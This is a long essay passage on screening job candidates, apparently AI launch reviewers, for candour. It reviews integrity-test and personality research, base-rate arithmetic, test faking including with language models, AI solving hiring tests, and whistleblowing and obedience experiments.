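Integrity tests deal with honesty more directly than the other methods, but their validity is disputed. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 correlations based on 576,460 data points and estimated a validity of .41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of job performance. The tests also predicted misconduct, though they predicted theft alone less well than a broad mix of disruptive behaviour. The correlations varied, but the analysis found them positive across settings.

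Almost twenty years later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) found much lower validity in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. They were responding to complaints that the research was often weak and relied on unpublished data from the companies that sell the tests. They kept 104 studies that met professional standards and measured the conduct of individuals. The average validity for job performance was .12, or .15 after correction for unreliable ratings. For misconduct at work it was .26, or .32 corrected.

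Two comparisons within those studies caused the most concern. For job performance, the corrected validity was .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in studies by others. For misconduct, it was .42 when employees reported their own behaviour, .11 when other people reported it, and .15 when researchers used employers' records.

Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, replied that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. They also objected to its correction for range restriction and its comparison of studies on one factor at a time. With such comparisons, a gap between publishers' studies and others could look like bias even if it came from differences in the tests used or the kinds of workers studied. They concluded that the lower estimates could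 not be considered accurate or reliable.

The test publishers also replied, in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They stressed that the new study had confirmed a meaningful link between the tests and misconduct, and attributed its more cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors defended their choices in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). Only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis had met their criteria.

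The two analyses drew on largely different evidence, which explains a good deal of their disagreement even if both teams calculated correctly. Range restriction seems to matter less, because an illustrative correction by Van Iddekinge and colleagues raised the figure for job performance only from .15 to .18. Ones and colleagues dispute how they made that correction, but it would have to be badly wrong to account for most of the distance to .41. Sackett and Schmitt (2012) examined the exchange in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*. The later table by Sackett and colleagues puts the average at .31 with a lower value of .05, a very wide range for a test that employers buy ready-made.

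Ones and colleagues are right that the gap between publishers' figures and independent ones does not prove bias, since a publisher may know its own test better and use it for the jobs it suits. But a buyer can't tell which explanation is correct, so it is safer to plan on the independent figure and to ask the seller for all its studies, including those with disappointing results.

The gap between self-reports and records matters more for candour. Employers' records miss any theft that nobody noticed, which would make a good test look weak. Self-reports can inflate a test's apparent accuracy, because people who admit on an overt test to taking stationery will probably admit it again in a survey a year later, and people who deny everything will deny it both times. The correlation of .42 could then partly reflect a steady willingness to admit things, in which case some of the more candid people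 would get the worst scores. None of these studies tested that explanation, but a company looking for people who volunteer unwelcome facts about themselves should rule it out before using an overt test.

### Honesty-Humility and misconduct

People who score higher on Honesty-Humility, the trait of sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, tend to report or show less workplace deviance, such as stealing from the employer, insulting colleagues or arriving late. Honesty-Humility has the strongest link with deviance of the six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality. Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model*, combined 27 samples with 8,875 people and found a correlation of −.35, or −.42 after correction for unreliable measurement. Conscientiousness was close behind, at −.39 after the same correction.

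The four parts of honesty-humility differ in how strongly they are related to deviance. Fairness, the tendency to avoid fraud, had a corrected correlation of −.52 with deviance, compared with −.36 for sincerity, −.30 for modesty and −.25 for greed avoidance. Fairness alone explained 19% of the differences in deviance between people, while all six broad traits together explained 24%. An employer worried about misconduct could therefore ask a few questions about fairness and skip most of a long questionnaire.

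These figures are weaker evidence for hiring than they seem. Pletzer and colleagues corrected for error in both the personality questionnaire and the measure of deviance, but an employer has to use the questionnaire with its errors. Only 1 of their 29 studies is labelled as a sample of applicants, who have more reason than others to present themselves as fair. The link was also weaker when researchers measured the trait and the conduct at different times, and in hiring the test always comes before the conduct.

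The trait's overlap with workplace deviance also weakens the case for using it to predict willingness to halt. Of its four parts, fairness predicts deviance best, because avoiding fraud is nearly the same thing as not stealing from one's employer. Greed avoidance predicts deviance least, though it seems more relevant to giving up valuable shares. Arriving late or insulting a colleague has little to do with greed, so a study of people who stood to lose a fortune might rank the four parts differently. Experiments on whistleblowing test more directly how personality relates to reporting.

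Low deviance is also an awkward proxy for willingness to halt, because deviance is defined as voluntary behaviour that breaks important norms of the organisation and so does harm. A reviewer who approves a doubtful model the day before launch may be following every norm her colleagues hold, while one who refuses to sign is more likely to look deviant to them. Tests that predict low deviance may therefore select people who go along with the organisation. Such people would probably halt a launch if the company's rules clearly required it, but they could sign if the rules were vague and everyone wanted to ship.

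### When the failure is rare

A method's validity measures how well it ranks people from best to worst. An employer who wants to keep out unsuitable reviewers also needs to know how often the method's warnings will be right, which depends on the base rate, the share of candidates who are unsuitable.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 5% of them would keep quiet or give way when it mattered. A screen flags 70% of the unsuitable candidates and wrongly flags 20% of the suitable ones.

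| | Unsuitable | Suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Passed | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 flagged candidates, or about 16%, are unsuitable. An interviewer who says that a flagged candidate can't be trusted would be wrong about five times out of six. The screen still lowers the share of unsuitable people from 5% among all applicants to 1.9% among those who pass. If the company hired 20 people at random from those who passed, the chance that at least one was unsuitable would be about 32%, compared with 64% with no screen.

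If 30% of candidates were unsuitable, the same screen would flag 210 people correctly and 140 wrongly, so 60% of flags would be right. But 90 of the 650 people who passed, or 14%, would also be unsuitable. A company that doesn't know its base rate of unsuitable candidates can't tell which of these situations it is in. A low number of flags doesn't show that unsuitable candidates are rare, because a weak screen with a high threshold also produces few flags.

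Assuming that a screen catches 70% is also optimistic. If the 50 unsuitable candidates are the lowest 5% on a normally distributed disposition, a screen would need a validity of about .58 to catch 35 of them while flagging 225 people. No single method in the first table has an average validity that high, even for predicting ordinary job performance. A screen with a validity of .42 and the same number of flags would catch about 27 unsuitable candidates and flag 198 suitable ones.

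*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, illustrates this arithmetic with a hypothetical polygraph screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. If a fairly accurate test is set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 innocent employees also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If the test is set to fail far fewer people, only 39 innocent employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for security screening of federal employees.

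Moving the threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other, as it did for launch reviewers A and C. To reduce both, an employer needs more information about each candidate. It could screen flagged candidates again with a different method and reject only those flagged both times. If the second screen had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 25 unsuitable and 38 suitable candidates would fail both. Roughly 39% of rejections would be right, although half the unsuitable candidates would get through. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a nervous candidate may do badly in both an interview and a role-play, and a well-rehearsed one may do well in both.

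## Faking, coaching and help from AI

Anyone can try to sound candid, and the less candid a candidate is, the less she will mind faking it. So whether an employer can trust the answers in a test of candour depends on the trait being tested. A coding test is harder to fake, because a person who can't program will normally fail it, however badly she wants the job.

Faking means answering a selection measure to look suitable rather than to describe oneself. It affects most questionnaires to some degree, but it is especially a problem for those that measure candour, because people who lack candour are the least likely to admit it. A disorganised applicant may fake a test of conscientiousness, but many disorganised people are truthful and will admit to missing deadlines.

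### How the stock question can pick the wrong people

Suppose Anthropic asks 100 candidates its question about the stock falling to zero. Sixty are candid and 40 are not, and four in five of each group would mind losing the money. The candid ones all answer truthfully. Of the other 40, 24 would mind but have learned the expected answer and give it.

| | Candid | Not candid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
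| Say they would mind | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Say they would accept it | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the interviewer passes only the people who say they would accept the loss, 12 of the 44 who pass are candid, or 27%. Since 60% of all the candidates are candid, the company would have done better on candour by choosing at random. Because 80% of the uncandid people pass, the question would help only if more than 80% of the candid ones didn't mind losing the money. The candidate on Blind who admitted they "would not be happy" belongs in the top row.

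In the question's defence, interviewers may score the reasoning and ignore the conclusion. A candidate who says she would hate the loss but still want the company to stop could then get full marks. The interviewer could also ask how large a loss would make her argue against stopping, and whether she has ever taken such a loss. This is a reasonable way to run the interview, but Anthropic hasn't published how it scores the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether its interviewers do this.

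Scoring the reasoning also changes what a coach has to teach. Once applicants know that interviewers favour mixed feelings, "I'd hate it, but I'd support it" becomes the expected answer, and people who pay thousands of dollars for coaching will learn to say it convincingly. Follow-up questions make faking harder, especially if they are about events rather than feelings. A candidate may also be good at reasoning aloud without having good judgement.

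### How far applicants raise their scores

Hu and Connelly's 2021 meta-analysis compared people's answers to personality questionnaires when a job or a place on a course depended on them with their answers when nothing did. When the stakes were high, scores were 0.59 standard deviations higher for conscientiousness and 0.44 higher for extraversion, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026). If scores are normally distributed, a rise of 0.59 standard deviations moves an average person to about the 72nd percentile. These figures are for broad traits. The wanted answer is even more obvious on an overt integrity test, but we can't infer from that how many applicants give it.

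Applicants may lie when asked whether they faked, just as they may when asked whether they are candid. One way to reduce this problem is the randomised response technique, in which each person privately uses a chance method, such as rolling a die, to decide whether to answer truthfully or give a fixed reply. Researchers know the odds, so they can estimate the share of fakers without learning whether any individual faked. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate from this technique that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their good qualities. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, gives the same figure for exaggeration and 15% for outright false answers. It also reports that 30% to 50% of applicants have misrepresented themselves at some point in a hiring process, but it does not separate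 interviews from questionnaires.

Faking changes who comes top because some people add a lot to their scores and others add nothing. If everyone added the same amount, and the scale had room for it, the same people would come top. If each of the 32% who exaggerate gains one standard deviation and is otherwise like the honest applicants, a company that hires the top tenth of scorers will fill nearly three-quarters of its places with exaggerators.

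ITB Academic Tests suggests that personality scores may be better for screening out very low scorers than for picking the highest. In the same example, about 94% of the lowest tenth answered honestly. For most traits, rejecting these people is tolerable because they really do score low. But a low scorer on a candour questionnaire has admitted to something like keeping quiet about a mistake, and the company would be rejecting her for admitting it.

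Researchers disagree about how much faking matters, and Tett and Simonet (2021) describe two main camps in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* summarises the argument that faking is a problem because it raises average scores, narrows the spread of scores and lowers reliability and validity. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found that personality tests were consistently more valid when little depended on the result. Most published validity studies tested current staff, so their figures for personality questionnaires are probably higher than an employer would get from applicants.

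The other camp sees some faking as a useful skill. In *The “g” in Faking*, Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) start from earlier findings that faking did not harm validity, and suggest that faking well takes intelligence because an applicant has to work out the ideal profile for a job and then match it. They measured this ability by checking how close people's faked answers came to experts' profiles for three common jobs. Somebody who does this well may also do well at work, so the test can still predict performance.

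That may reassure an employer hiring salespeople, but a launch reviewer who is skilled at working out what people want to hear and saying it is close to what the company is trying to avoid. She could get excellent ratings from the head of product, so faking could ruin the prediction of candour even if it did no harm to the prediction of job performance.

### Can anyone spot it?

Watching candidates is a poor way to catch fakers. In laboratory studies, people judging whether a stranger is lying are usually right only slightly more than half the time. Suppose an interviewer is right 55% of the time, and 60 of 200 candidates are faking. She will suspect 33 of the fakers and 63 of the honest candidates, so about 34% of her suspicions will be correct. If she suspected candidates at random, about 30% would be. A real interviewer may do better by asking follow-up questions and checking facts, but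 probably not by watching candidates' faces.

Test publishers have tried to detect faking by adding social desirability scales to their questionnaires. These scales contain statements such as "I have never lied in my life", and anyone who agrees is assumed to be faking. But some people who say they have never stolen anything are telling the truth. Hogrefe, which has long used such safeguards in its own tests, reports that scores on these scales rise with conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, so a company that uses them could mark down its most scrupulous applicants. When researchers use the scales to adjust personality scores, validity often stays the same or falls.

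An overclaiming questionnaire asks candidates how familiar they are with a list of things, some of which don't exist. Anyone who claims to know an invented item has overclaimed. But Hogrefe notes that overclaiming scores also rise with cognitive ability, so marking candidates down for high scores could penalise the abler ones.

Warnings against faking work somewhat better than detection. *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and colleagues, 2025) pooled the research on these warnings, and ITB Academic Tests gives the overall reduction as 0.31 standard deviations, about half of the 0.59 that applicants add on conscientiousness. *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment* (Feeney, Goffin and colleagues, 2023) cites reductions of up to 50% from earlier work, but notes that threatening messages can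 turn applicants against the test. It tested gentler wordings, including an appeal to morality, on 466 military trainees.

A warning can also make honest, self-critical people anxious. If a company warns that it will detect all faking, it is making a false claim to candidates while testing their candour.

### Forced-choice questionnaires

A forced-choice questionnaire makes faking harder by not letting candidates agree with everything.

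1. The test's authors write statements that each describe one trait, and ask a group of people how good each statement makes a person look.
2. They pair statements that look equally good but describe different traits. An example from ITB Academic Tests is "I am a highly reliable team player" against "I am an effective problem-solver".
3. The candidate picks the one that describes her better. She can't claim both.
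4. After many such choices, the scorer counts how often she picked each trait, or fits a statistical model to the pattern.

If a test has 20 pairs that each set reliability against problem-solving, and scoring simply counts a candidate's choices, the two scores always add up to 20. Someone excellent at both might get 10 and 10, and so might someone hopeless at both. The counts show which trait is stronger within a person, but an employer wants to compare people. A statistical model can recover some of that comparison if the test has enough well-chosen items.

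A 2023 meta-analysis by Speer and others, which ITB Academic Tests cites, found that people still faked on forced-choice tests, but generally less than on ordinary rating scales.

Statements about candour are hard to pair fairly. A test writer might set "I tell people bad news early" against "I keep a team's spirits up", and people in general might find the two equally attractive, but anyone applying to be a launch reviewer knows which to choose. The test writer would have to match the statements for that job, and rematch them whenever applicants' idea of what the company wanted changed.

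### Language models as fakers

Applicants who want to fake a personality test no longer have to work out the ideal answers themselves. In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper fake two personality tests, one that people find easy to fake and one that they find harder. GPT-4 did best, and on average faked better than 99.6% of students on the easy test and 91.8% on the harder one. According to Hogrefe, later work by the same pair found that models were worse at faking integrity than more common traits. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may not have the same weaknesses.

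The advantage over people looked smaller two years later. In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Both were told to look as good as possible for a specific job. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently beat the people. Working adults may know better than students what employers like, which could explain part of the difference from 2023. Also, the 100 runs of ChatGPT all came from one system, so they don't vary the way 100 people do.

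Robie and colleagues also tested an impression management scale, which is a kind of social desirability scale, and an overclaiming questionnaire. Coaching, which here meant revealing that the test contained such checks, hardly changed impression management scores for people or for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's overclaiming scores fell enough that, according to Hogrefe, they no longer differed meaningfully from those of the human participants. An applicant using ChatGPT can therefore get past the overclaiming check by mentioning it in the prompt.

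In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool found little evidence of large-scale score inflation among real job applicants. They compared large archives of applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were statistically significant, as tiny changes in large samples often are, but they were close to zero and not consistently upward.

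The two sets of findings are consistent. Everyone in the experiments was trying to fake, so the results show what ChatGPT can do for a determined applicant. The archives also include applicants who didn't use it. Some of those who did would have exaggerated anyway, and if ChatGPT fakes about as well as a working adult, it helped them little.

Large gains by a few applicants also have little effect on the average. If 5% of applicants used AI and each gained one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, but those applicants would fill more than a third of the places in the top 1%. A company that turns away nearly everyone should worry about the top of the distribution, which the average barely reflects.

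A steady average also doesn't show that individuals told the truth. If a third of applicants exaggerated both before and after ChatGPT's release, the average would stay the same. Dabdoub and Pool studied change from a baseline that already included pre-2022 faking.

### Live help and the vanishing take-home test

In a remote interview, the candidate can use a screen that the interviewer can't see. *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, by Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, reports that some candidates used AI in real time to answer screening questions and others altered their appearance on video with AI filters. Some seemed to be repeating questions that a language model had generated in advance. Live help weakens follow-up questions, the culture interview's best defence, because a model can suggest replies to those too. Holding the interview in person would prevent live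 help, but not rehearsal.

AI can quickly weaken the protection that work samples seem to offer by requiring a candidate to produce something. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimisation team, describes how this happened to the team's hiring test. From early 2024, candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated AI chip, and could use AI as they would at work. More than 1,000 people completed the test. By May 2025, more than half of them would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the time limit.

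Hume found the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle, started the new version of the test there and cut the time limit to two hours. That version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in under an hour. By two hours, the model had matched the best human score, which came from a candidate who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

Some colleagues wanted to ban AI. Hume decided against it, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still contribute to the real work when they have AI. He also rejected asking candidates to beat what Claude achieves alone, since they would spend half their time reading the problem while Claude got ahead. He built a replacement from one of the hardest optimisations he had done at Anthropic, but Claude solved that as well. He finally succeeded with a set of strange puzzles that used a tiny instruction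 set and were quite unlike the job. "Realism may be a luxury we no longer have," he wrote. Later models may have solved the puzzles too.

A coding test loses some value when it is made less realistic, but it remains usable because a clever person can show her skill on an odd puzzle. A test of judgement about launches would lose much more. A file of test results with three suspicious runs is useful because it resembles the job, but a language model can now read the file and draft a sensible recommendation. An employer could let candidates use AI to prepare, then meet them in person, change one of the findings and ask whether they would still sign off. That would at least test whether candidates understand their own recommendations.

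Hume could also see whether his test worked, because engineering skill shows much sooner than candour does. The top scorer from the first batch soon found a way round a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, though that is only one anecdote.

### Asking about things that other people saw

Questions with checkable answers discourage exaggeration. Hogrefe contrasts the statement "I take on extra work" with a question about how many hours of overtime the candidate worked last month. An interviewer could similarly ask a launch reviewer which release she last delayed, what she had found and who else was there. She can still lie, but a phone call could disprove her answer. Confidentiality will sometimes prevent that call, especially if her last employer is a competitor.

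A structured reference check works like a structured interview, but with referees answering the questions. The usual weakness is that candidates choose referees who like them, so an AI company could ask to speak to someone whose plans the candidate once opposed. A former manager's complaint that the candidate held up a release for a week is useful evidence if the caller also asks what the candidate had found. The referee's candour matters too, because a manager who wants to be rid of someone may praise her warmly.

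Unannounced observation doesn't rely on candidates' descriptions of themselves. Some police forces stage situations to see whether officers behave honestly when they think no one is checking. An AI company could do something similar with a work sample. After a candidate submits her recommendation, the company could send her one more file "for completeness", which shows that part of her analysis was wrong. It would then see whether she reports the error without being asked, when doing so could lose her the job. This would give it a small sample of her candour.

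The trick stops working once a candidate describes it on Blind, the anonymous workplace forum. A company could also plant faults in real evaluations during a new reviewer's first months. These would be harder to leak and would show something closer to the reviewer's typical performance. But if staff learn that an alarming result may be a drill, they may treat a real one as a drill.

### The search for a test that nobody can game

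Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, proposed a more ambitious remedy, manipulation-proof measures of malevolent traits that would play a part in hiring like that of a security clearance. They worry about people with strongly Machiavellian, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits gaining power over governments or advanced AI. Most measures of these traits are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent person with something to hide can lie in both.

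The measures Althaus and Baumann suggest all have gaps. Reports from former colleagues are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but a charming person may have fooled those colleagues, and a ruthless one could bribe them. Performance tests that conceal which trait they measure seemed to have low validity, based on what Althaus and Baumann call a cursory reading. Brain scans might detect a lack of distress at another person's pain. But researchers need known psychopaths to develop such a test, and the ones they can study have mostly been diagnosed, often after committing a crime. Althaus and Baumann are most worried about those who have avoided detection. They also warn that a government could use a trusted test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

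No such measure appears to have come into use since. *What is malevolence?*, a follow-up to their article, still describes dark traits as hard to measure reliably and notes that people who have them tend to hide them. Anonymous surveys get franker answers. In one that it cites, over 16% of more than 37,000 people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they themselves ended up worse off. Few of them would admit this when applying to an AI company. Physical measures such as startle responses and brain signals are harder to fake, but they vary for many reasons unrelated to character, so they may still reveal less about an individual than a questionnaire does.

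Most of the candidates this screening needs to catch are not malevolent, so even a perfect test of malevolence would miss them. A reviewer may say nothing about three odd test runs the day before a launch because she likes her colleagues and doesn't want to spoil their week.

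## Experiments in which people could refuse, report or warn

A reviewer who keeps quiet to spare her colleagues leaves no record of it, so this behaviour is hard to study at work. Psychologists and economists have staged situations in which people could refuse an order, report a wrong or warn of a danger. Most participants were students, and none had much to lose. But researchers could observe what people did, which they can't do with a questionnaire, and in several experiments they also measured personality.

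### Recruiting friends for a harmful study

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, studied 149 undergraduates at the VU University in Amsterdam, who took part for €7 or course credit. A stern, formally dressed experimenter first asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then said that he and an Italian colleague had isolated six people in Rome, who could not see or hear anything. All six had panicked, and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on because stopping would have spoiled the data. He wanted to repeat the study on students in Amsterdam, and a university committee was deciding whether to allow it.

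The experimenter asked the student to write a message persuading the friends she had just named to take part in the isolation study, which did not exist. He left her alone for three minutes to think, then took her to a computer in a second room. The message had to be enthusiastic, use at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and leave out the harmful effects. He then left the room for seven minutes. The room also had a mailbox and a pile of committee forms, and she could report the study anonymously by ticking a box on a form. She could refuse at any point without penalty.

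| | Reported the study | Did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to write the message | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Wrote the message | 9 | 114 | 123 |
| Total | 14 | 135 | 149 |

Nine of the students who reported the study had first written the message, which the usual summary (77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported) doesn't show. Refusing to write the message is a little like halting a launch, and filling in the form to report the study is a little like candour. A launch reviewer has to do both, but only 5 of the 149 students did.

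Some of the 21 who refused without reporting may not have realised they could do more. The experimenter noticed that they mostly decided in the first room, then avoided conversation and eye contact. A company could partly address this by showing staff where to report. An anonymous channel also seems worthwhile, since nine of the 14 reports came from people who had not refused the experimenter to his face.

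Bocchiaro and colleagues described the same situation to 138 other students at the university and asked what they would do. Only 3.6% said they would comply, while 31.9% said they would refuse and 64.5% said they would report it. They expected students in general to comply more often, but still put the figure at only 18.8%.

This suggests that hypothetical interview questions are a poor way to screen candidates. If 1,000 candidates resembled these students, 230 would refuse or report, and 36 would tell an interviewer that they would comply. Rejecting those 36 would raise the share of remaining candidates who would refuse or report only from 23% to 24%, even if all 36 were right about themselves. The students were not competing for a job, so most of them probably believed their answers.

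The comparison is limited because nobody both made a prediction and faced the real choice, so we can't tell whether the students who expected to report would at least have been more likely to do so than the others. A written description also draws attention to the mailbox, while people in the room had to notice it.

Workplace research has found a similar gap. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled studies of whistleblowing in a 2005 meta-analysis. According to Bartuli, Mir Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, the analysis cast doubt on whether factors such as the seriousness of the wrongdoing and the fear of retaliation influence reporting. Once it separated actual reporting from the intention to report, only a stronger ethical climate in the organisation still made reporting more likely, and the effect was small. Employers should therefore be wary of any measure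 that researchers have checked only against what people say they would do.

### Why 14 reporters can't settle the question of personality

After the experiment, the Amsterdam students filled in a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire. Average scores on the six traits did not differ significantly between those who complied, refused and reported. However, 14 reporters are too few to show that personality made no difference. Bocchiaro and colleagues thought they would have needed more than 250 participants to detect differences reliably.

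Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, converted the published averages into correlations with reporting. People who reported tended to score lower on emotionality (−.25), which covers fearfulness and sentimentality, and higher on openness to experience (.23). Fischer and colleagues class both correlations as medium-sized. The correlation for Honesty-Humility was .02.

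A correlation of .25 among 149 people would normally be significant. Fischer and colleagues probably used a conversion meant for groups of equal size, in which .25 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between reporters and others. With 14 people in one group, the margin of error on such a gap is about 0.55 standard deviations either way, so the true gap in emotionality could be anywhere from zero to a full standard deviation. The same margin applies to Honesty-Humility, so reporters in general could score half a standard deviation higher on it even though this sample showed almost no gap. These results are too imprecise to justify an employer choosing fearless candidates or dismissing personality tests.

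### Reporting a manager who keeps charity money

Bartuli and colleagues ran an experiment in which reporting cost money. They seated 222 students at the University of Paderborn in separate cubicles and had them guess the number of marbles in a jar. The half who guessed best became managers, and each was paired anonymously with an employee from the other half. Each pair played the staff of a company's branch in South Africa and earned money by counting how often the digit 7 appeared in blocks of numbers. If the count was good enough, the manager earned 6 taler and the employee 4 (8 taler were worth €1).

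After five rounds, the company's headquarters began giving the manager another 10 taler each round to pass on to a real charity for children orphaned by HIV. The manager could keep the money for the pair instead, again split 6 and 4. The employee then learned of this and could accept it or report it. Headquarters had no other way of finding out.

An employee who accepted the money earned 8 taler a round. If she reported it, the charity received that round's money and all later payments, but headquarters dissolved the pair and she earned 3 taler in each remaining round. Reporting at the first opportunity could cost her nearly €7, in a session that paid about €15 on average.

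In 88 of the 111 pairs, the manager took the charity's money at least once. Of the 88 employees in those pairs, 33 reported it and 55 never did. Only 10 of the 33 reported it the first time. The other 23 took their share at first, many of them for several rounds.

Of the 33 reports, 25 came in the last six of the 11 rounds in which money could go missing, when reporting had become much cheaper. Thirty-four employees had a manager who took the money as soon as it was available. Five of them reported it in that round, none in the next four rounds, and 10 later on. Guilt may have built up over time, but the falling cost of reporting probably contributed to the later reports. A company would want a launch reviewer to speak up in the first round, but only 11% of these employees did.

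The personality results were stronger than those in Amsterdam. On an Honesty-Humility scale from 1 to 5, reporters averaged 3.38 and silent employees 3.00, a gap of about 0.64 standard deviations. At that gap, a randomly chosen reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen silent employee about two times in three. Altruism scores did not differ significantly, although the 10 who reported at once had the highest.

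Fairness and greed avoidance accounted for most of the link. In the research on workplace deviance, greed avoidance had the weakest link of the trait's four parts, so it may matter more when honesty costs money. However, the evidence for greed avoidance alone is thin. The researchers also left out the questions on modesty to save time.

Bartuli and colleagues overstate their results when they call them encouraging evidence that such questionnaires are a valid screening tool, because the students answered the questions after the game. Students who had just taken charity money may have found it more awkward to claim that they would never take a bribe than students who had given it up. In hiring, candidates answer the questionnaire first, and they want the job. The samples are also so small that the difference between the Paderborn and Amsterdam results for Honesty-Humility could be due to chance.

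### Measuring personality before the decision

In *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025) had 724 people complete the HEXACO personality questionnaire online. A week later, participants imagined being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was cutting costs and sending patients home very early, and chose whether to disclose this to someone who could act on it. Honesty-Humility did not significantly predict their choice, and the six HEXACO traits together explained about 3% of the variation in it. The sample was large enough to make a link as strong as the one in Paderborn unlikely.

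The earlier link may have arisen partly because personality was measured after people had made their choice. But the hypothetical choice could also have hidden a real link, because nobody lost anything by choosing to report, and greed avoidance would have little effect when no money is at stake. To answer the employer's question, researchers would have to measure personality first and then give people a real choice in which they would lose something by reporting.

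Participants who thought the hospital's conduct was more wrong were more likely to report it, with a correlation of .20. That judgement was at least as closely related to the choice as all six traits combined, which is a reason to give candidates real cases to assess. Participants higher in Honesty-Humility tended to prefer reporting inside the organisation rather than to the media or the authorities. An AI company might welcome that, but the effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis.

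Fischer and colleagues suspect that studies of personality and whistleblowing conflict partly because each set-up calls on different traits. They divide the decision into four phases, which can overlap or repeat:

- noticing something and judging it to be wrong
- feeling personally responsible for correcting it
- thinking of possible responses and choosing one
- weighing the costs and benefits

In Paderborn, a message on the screen told employees exactly what the manager had done, so they mainly had to consider the cost. The Amsterdam students had to judge for themselves whether the isolation study was unethical and notice that the form offered a way to object. A launch reviewer who sees three odd test runs must first work out whether anything is wrong.

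The framework is a sensible way to plan new experiments. It is less convincing as an explanation of the old ones, because a theory in which any trait may matter in some situation can fit almost any mixture of results once they are known.

### Electric shocks on a game show

In Stanley Milgram's first obedience experiment, in the 1960s, 65% of participants followed orders to give a stranger what looked like lethal electric shocks. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) studied adults from the Paris area who had taken part in a newer version staged as a television game show.

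Someone who appeared to be a producer told each participant they would help test a new quiz. A rigged draw made the participant the questioner and an accomplice the contestant. Staff strapped the contestant to a chair in a closed chamber, and the questioner sat in front of a studio audience and read out word puzzles. After each wrong answer she had to give him a stronger shock, rising in steps of 20 volts to 460. The shocks were fake, but she heard recordings of grunts, then screams and pleas to stop, then silence after 420 volts. If she hesitated, the host, a weather presenter on national television, urged her on with lines such as "go on, we are taking all responsibility for this".

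In the standard version, 81% carried on to the end. In another, a production assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and said the game should stop because it was immoral, but 74% still carried on to the end. Obedience fell to 28% when the host left the stage, although only seven people took part in that version.

About eight months later, interviewers telephoned 66 of the participants, said they were conducting an opinion poll, and asked them to describe themselves using a list of 40 adjectives. Participants who scored higher on conscientiousness had given stronger shocks (a correlation of .34), as had those who scored higher on agreeableness (.26). The other three traits measured showed no link to the strength of the shocks.

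Employers often select for conscientiousness, which correlates with good performance and low misconduct. But if the game-show correlation is right and applies to applicants, a company that hired only the most conscientious tenth would hire people about 0.6 standard deviations more obedient than the average applicant. A reviewer who submits her reports on time because she wants to meet expectations could approve a doubtful launch for the same reason. Agreeableness poses a similar risk, particularly where interviewers favour candidates who seem easy to work with.

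With 66 people, though, the correlation for conscientiousness could be anywhere from .11 to .54, and the one for agreeableness from .03 to .47. At .11, the most conscientious tenth would be only about 0.2 standard deviations more obedient than average. The delay is another weakness, because someone who had gone all the way to 460 volts may have come to think of herself as dutiful in order to live with it. Bègue and colleagues accept that the show could have changed how people answered, but consider a strong effect unlikely because personality is fairly stable and much time had passed.

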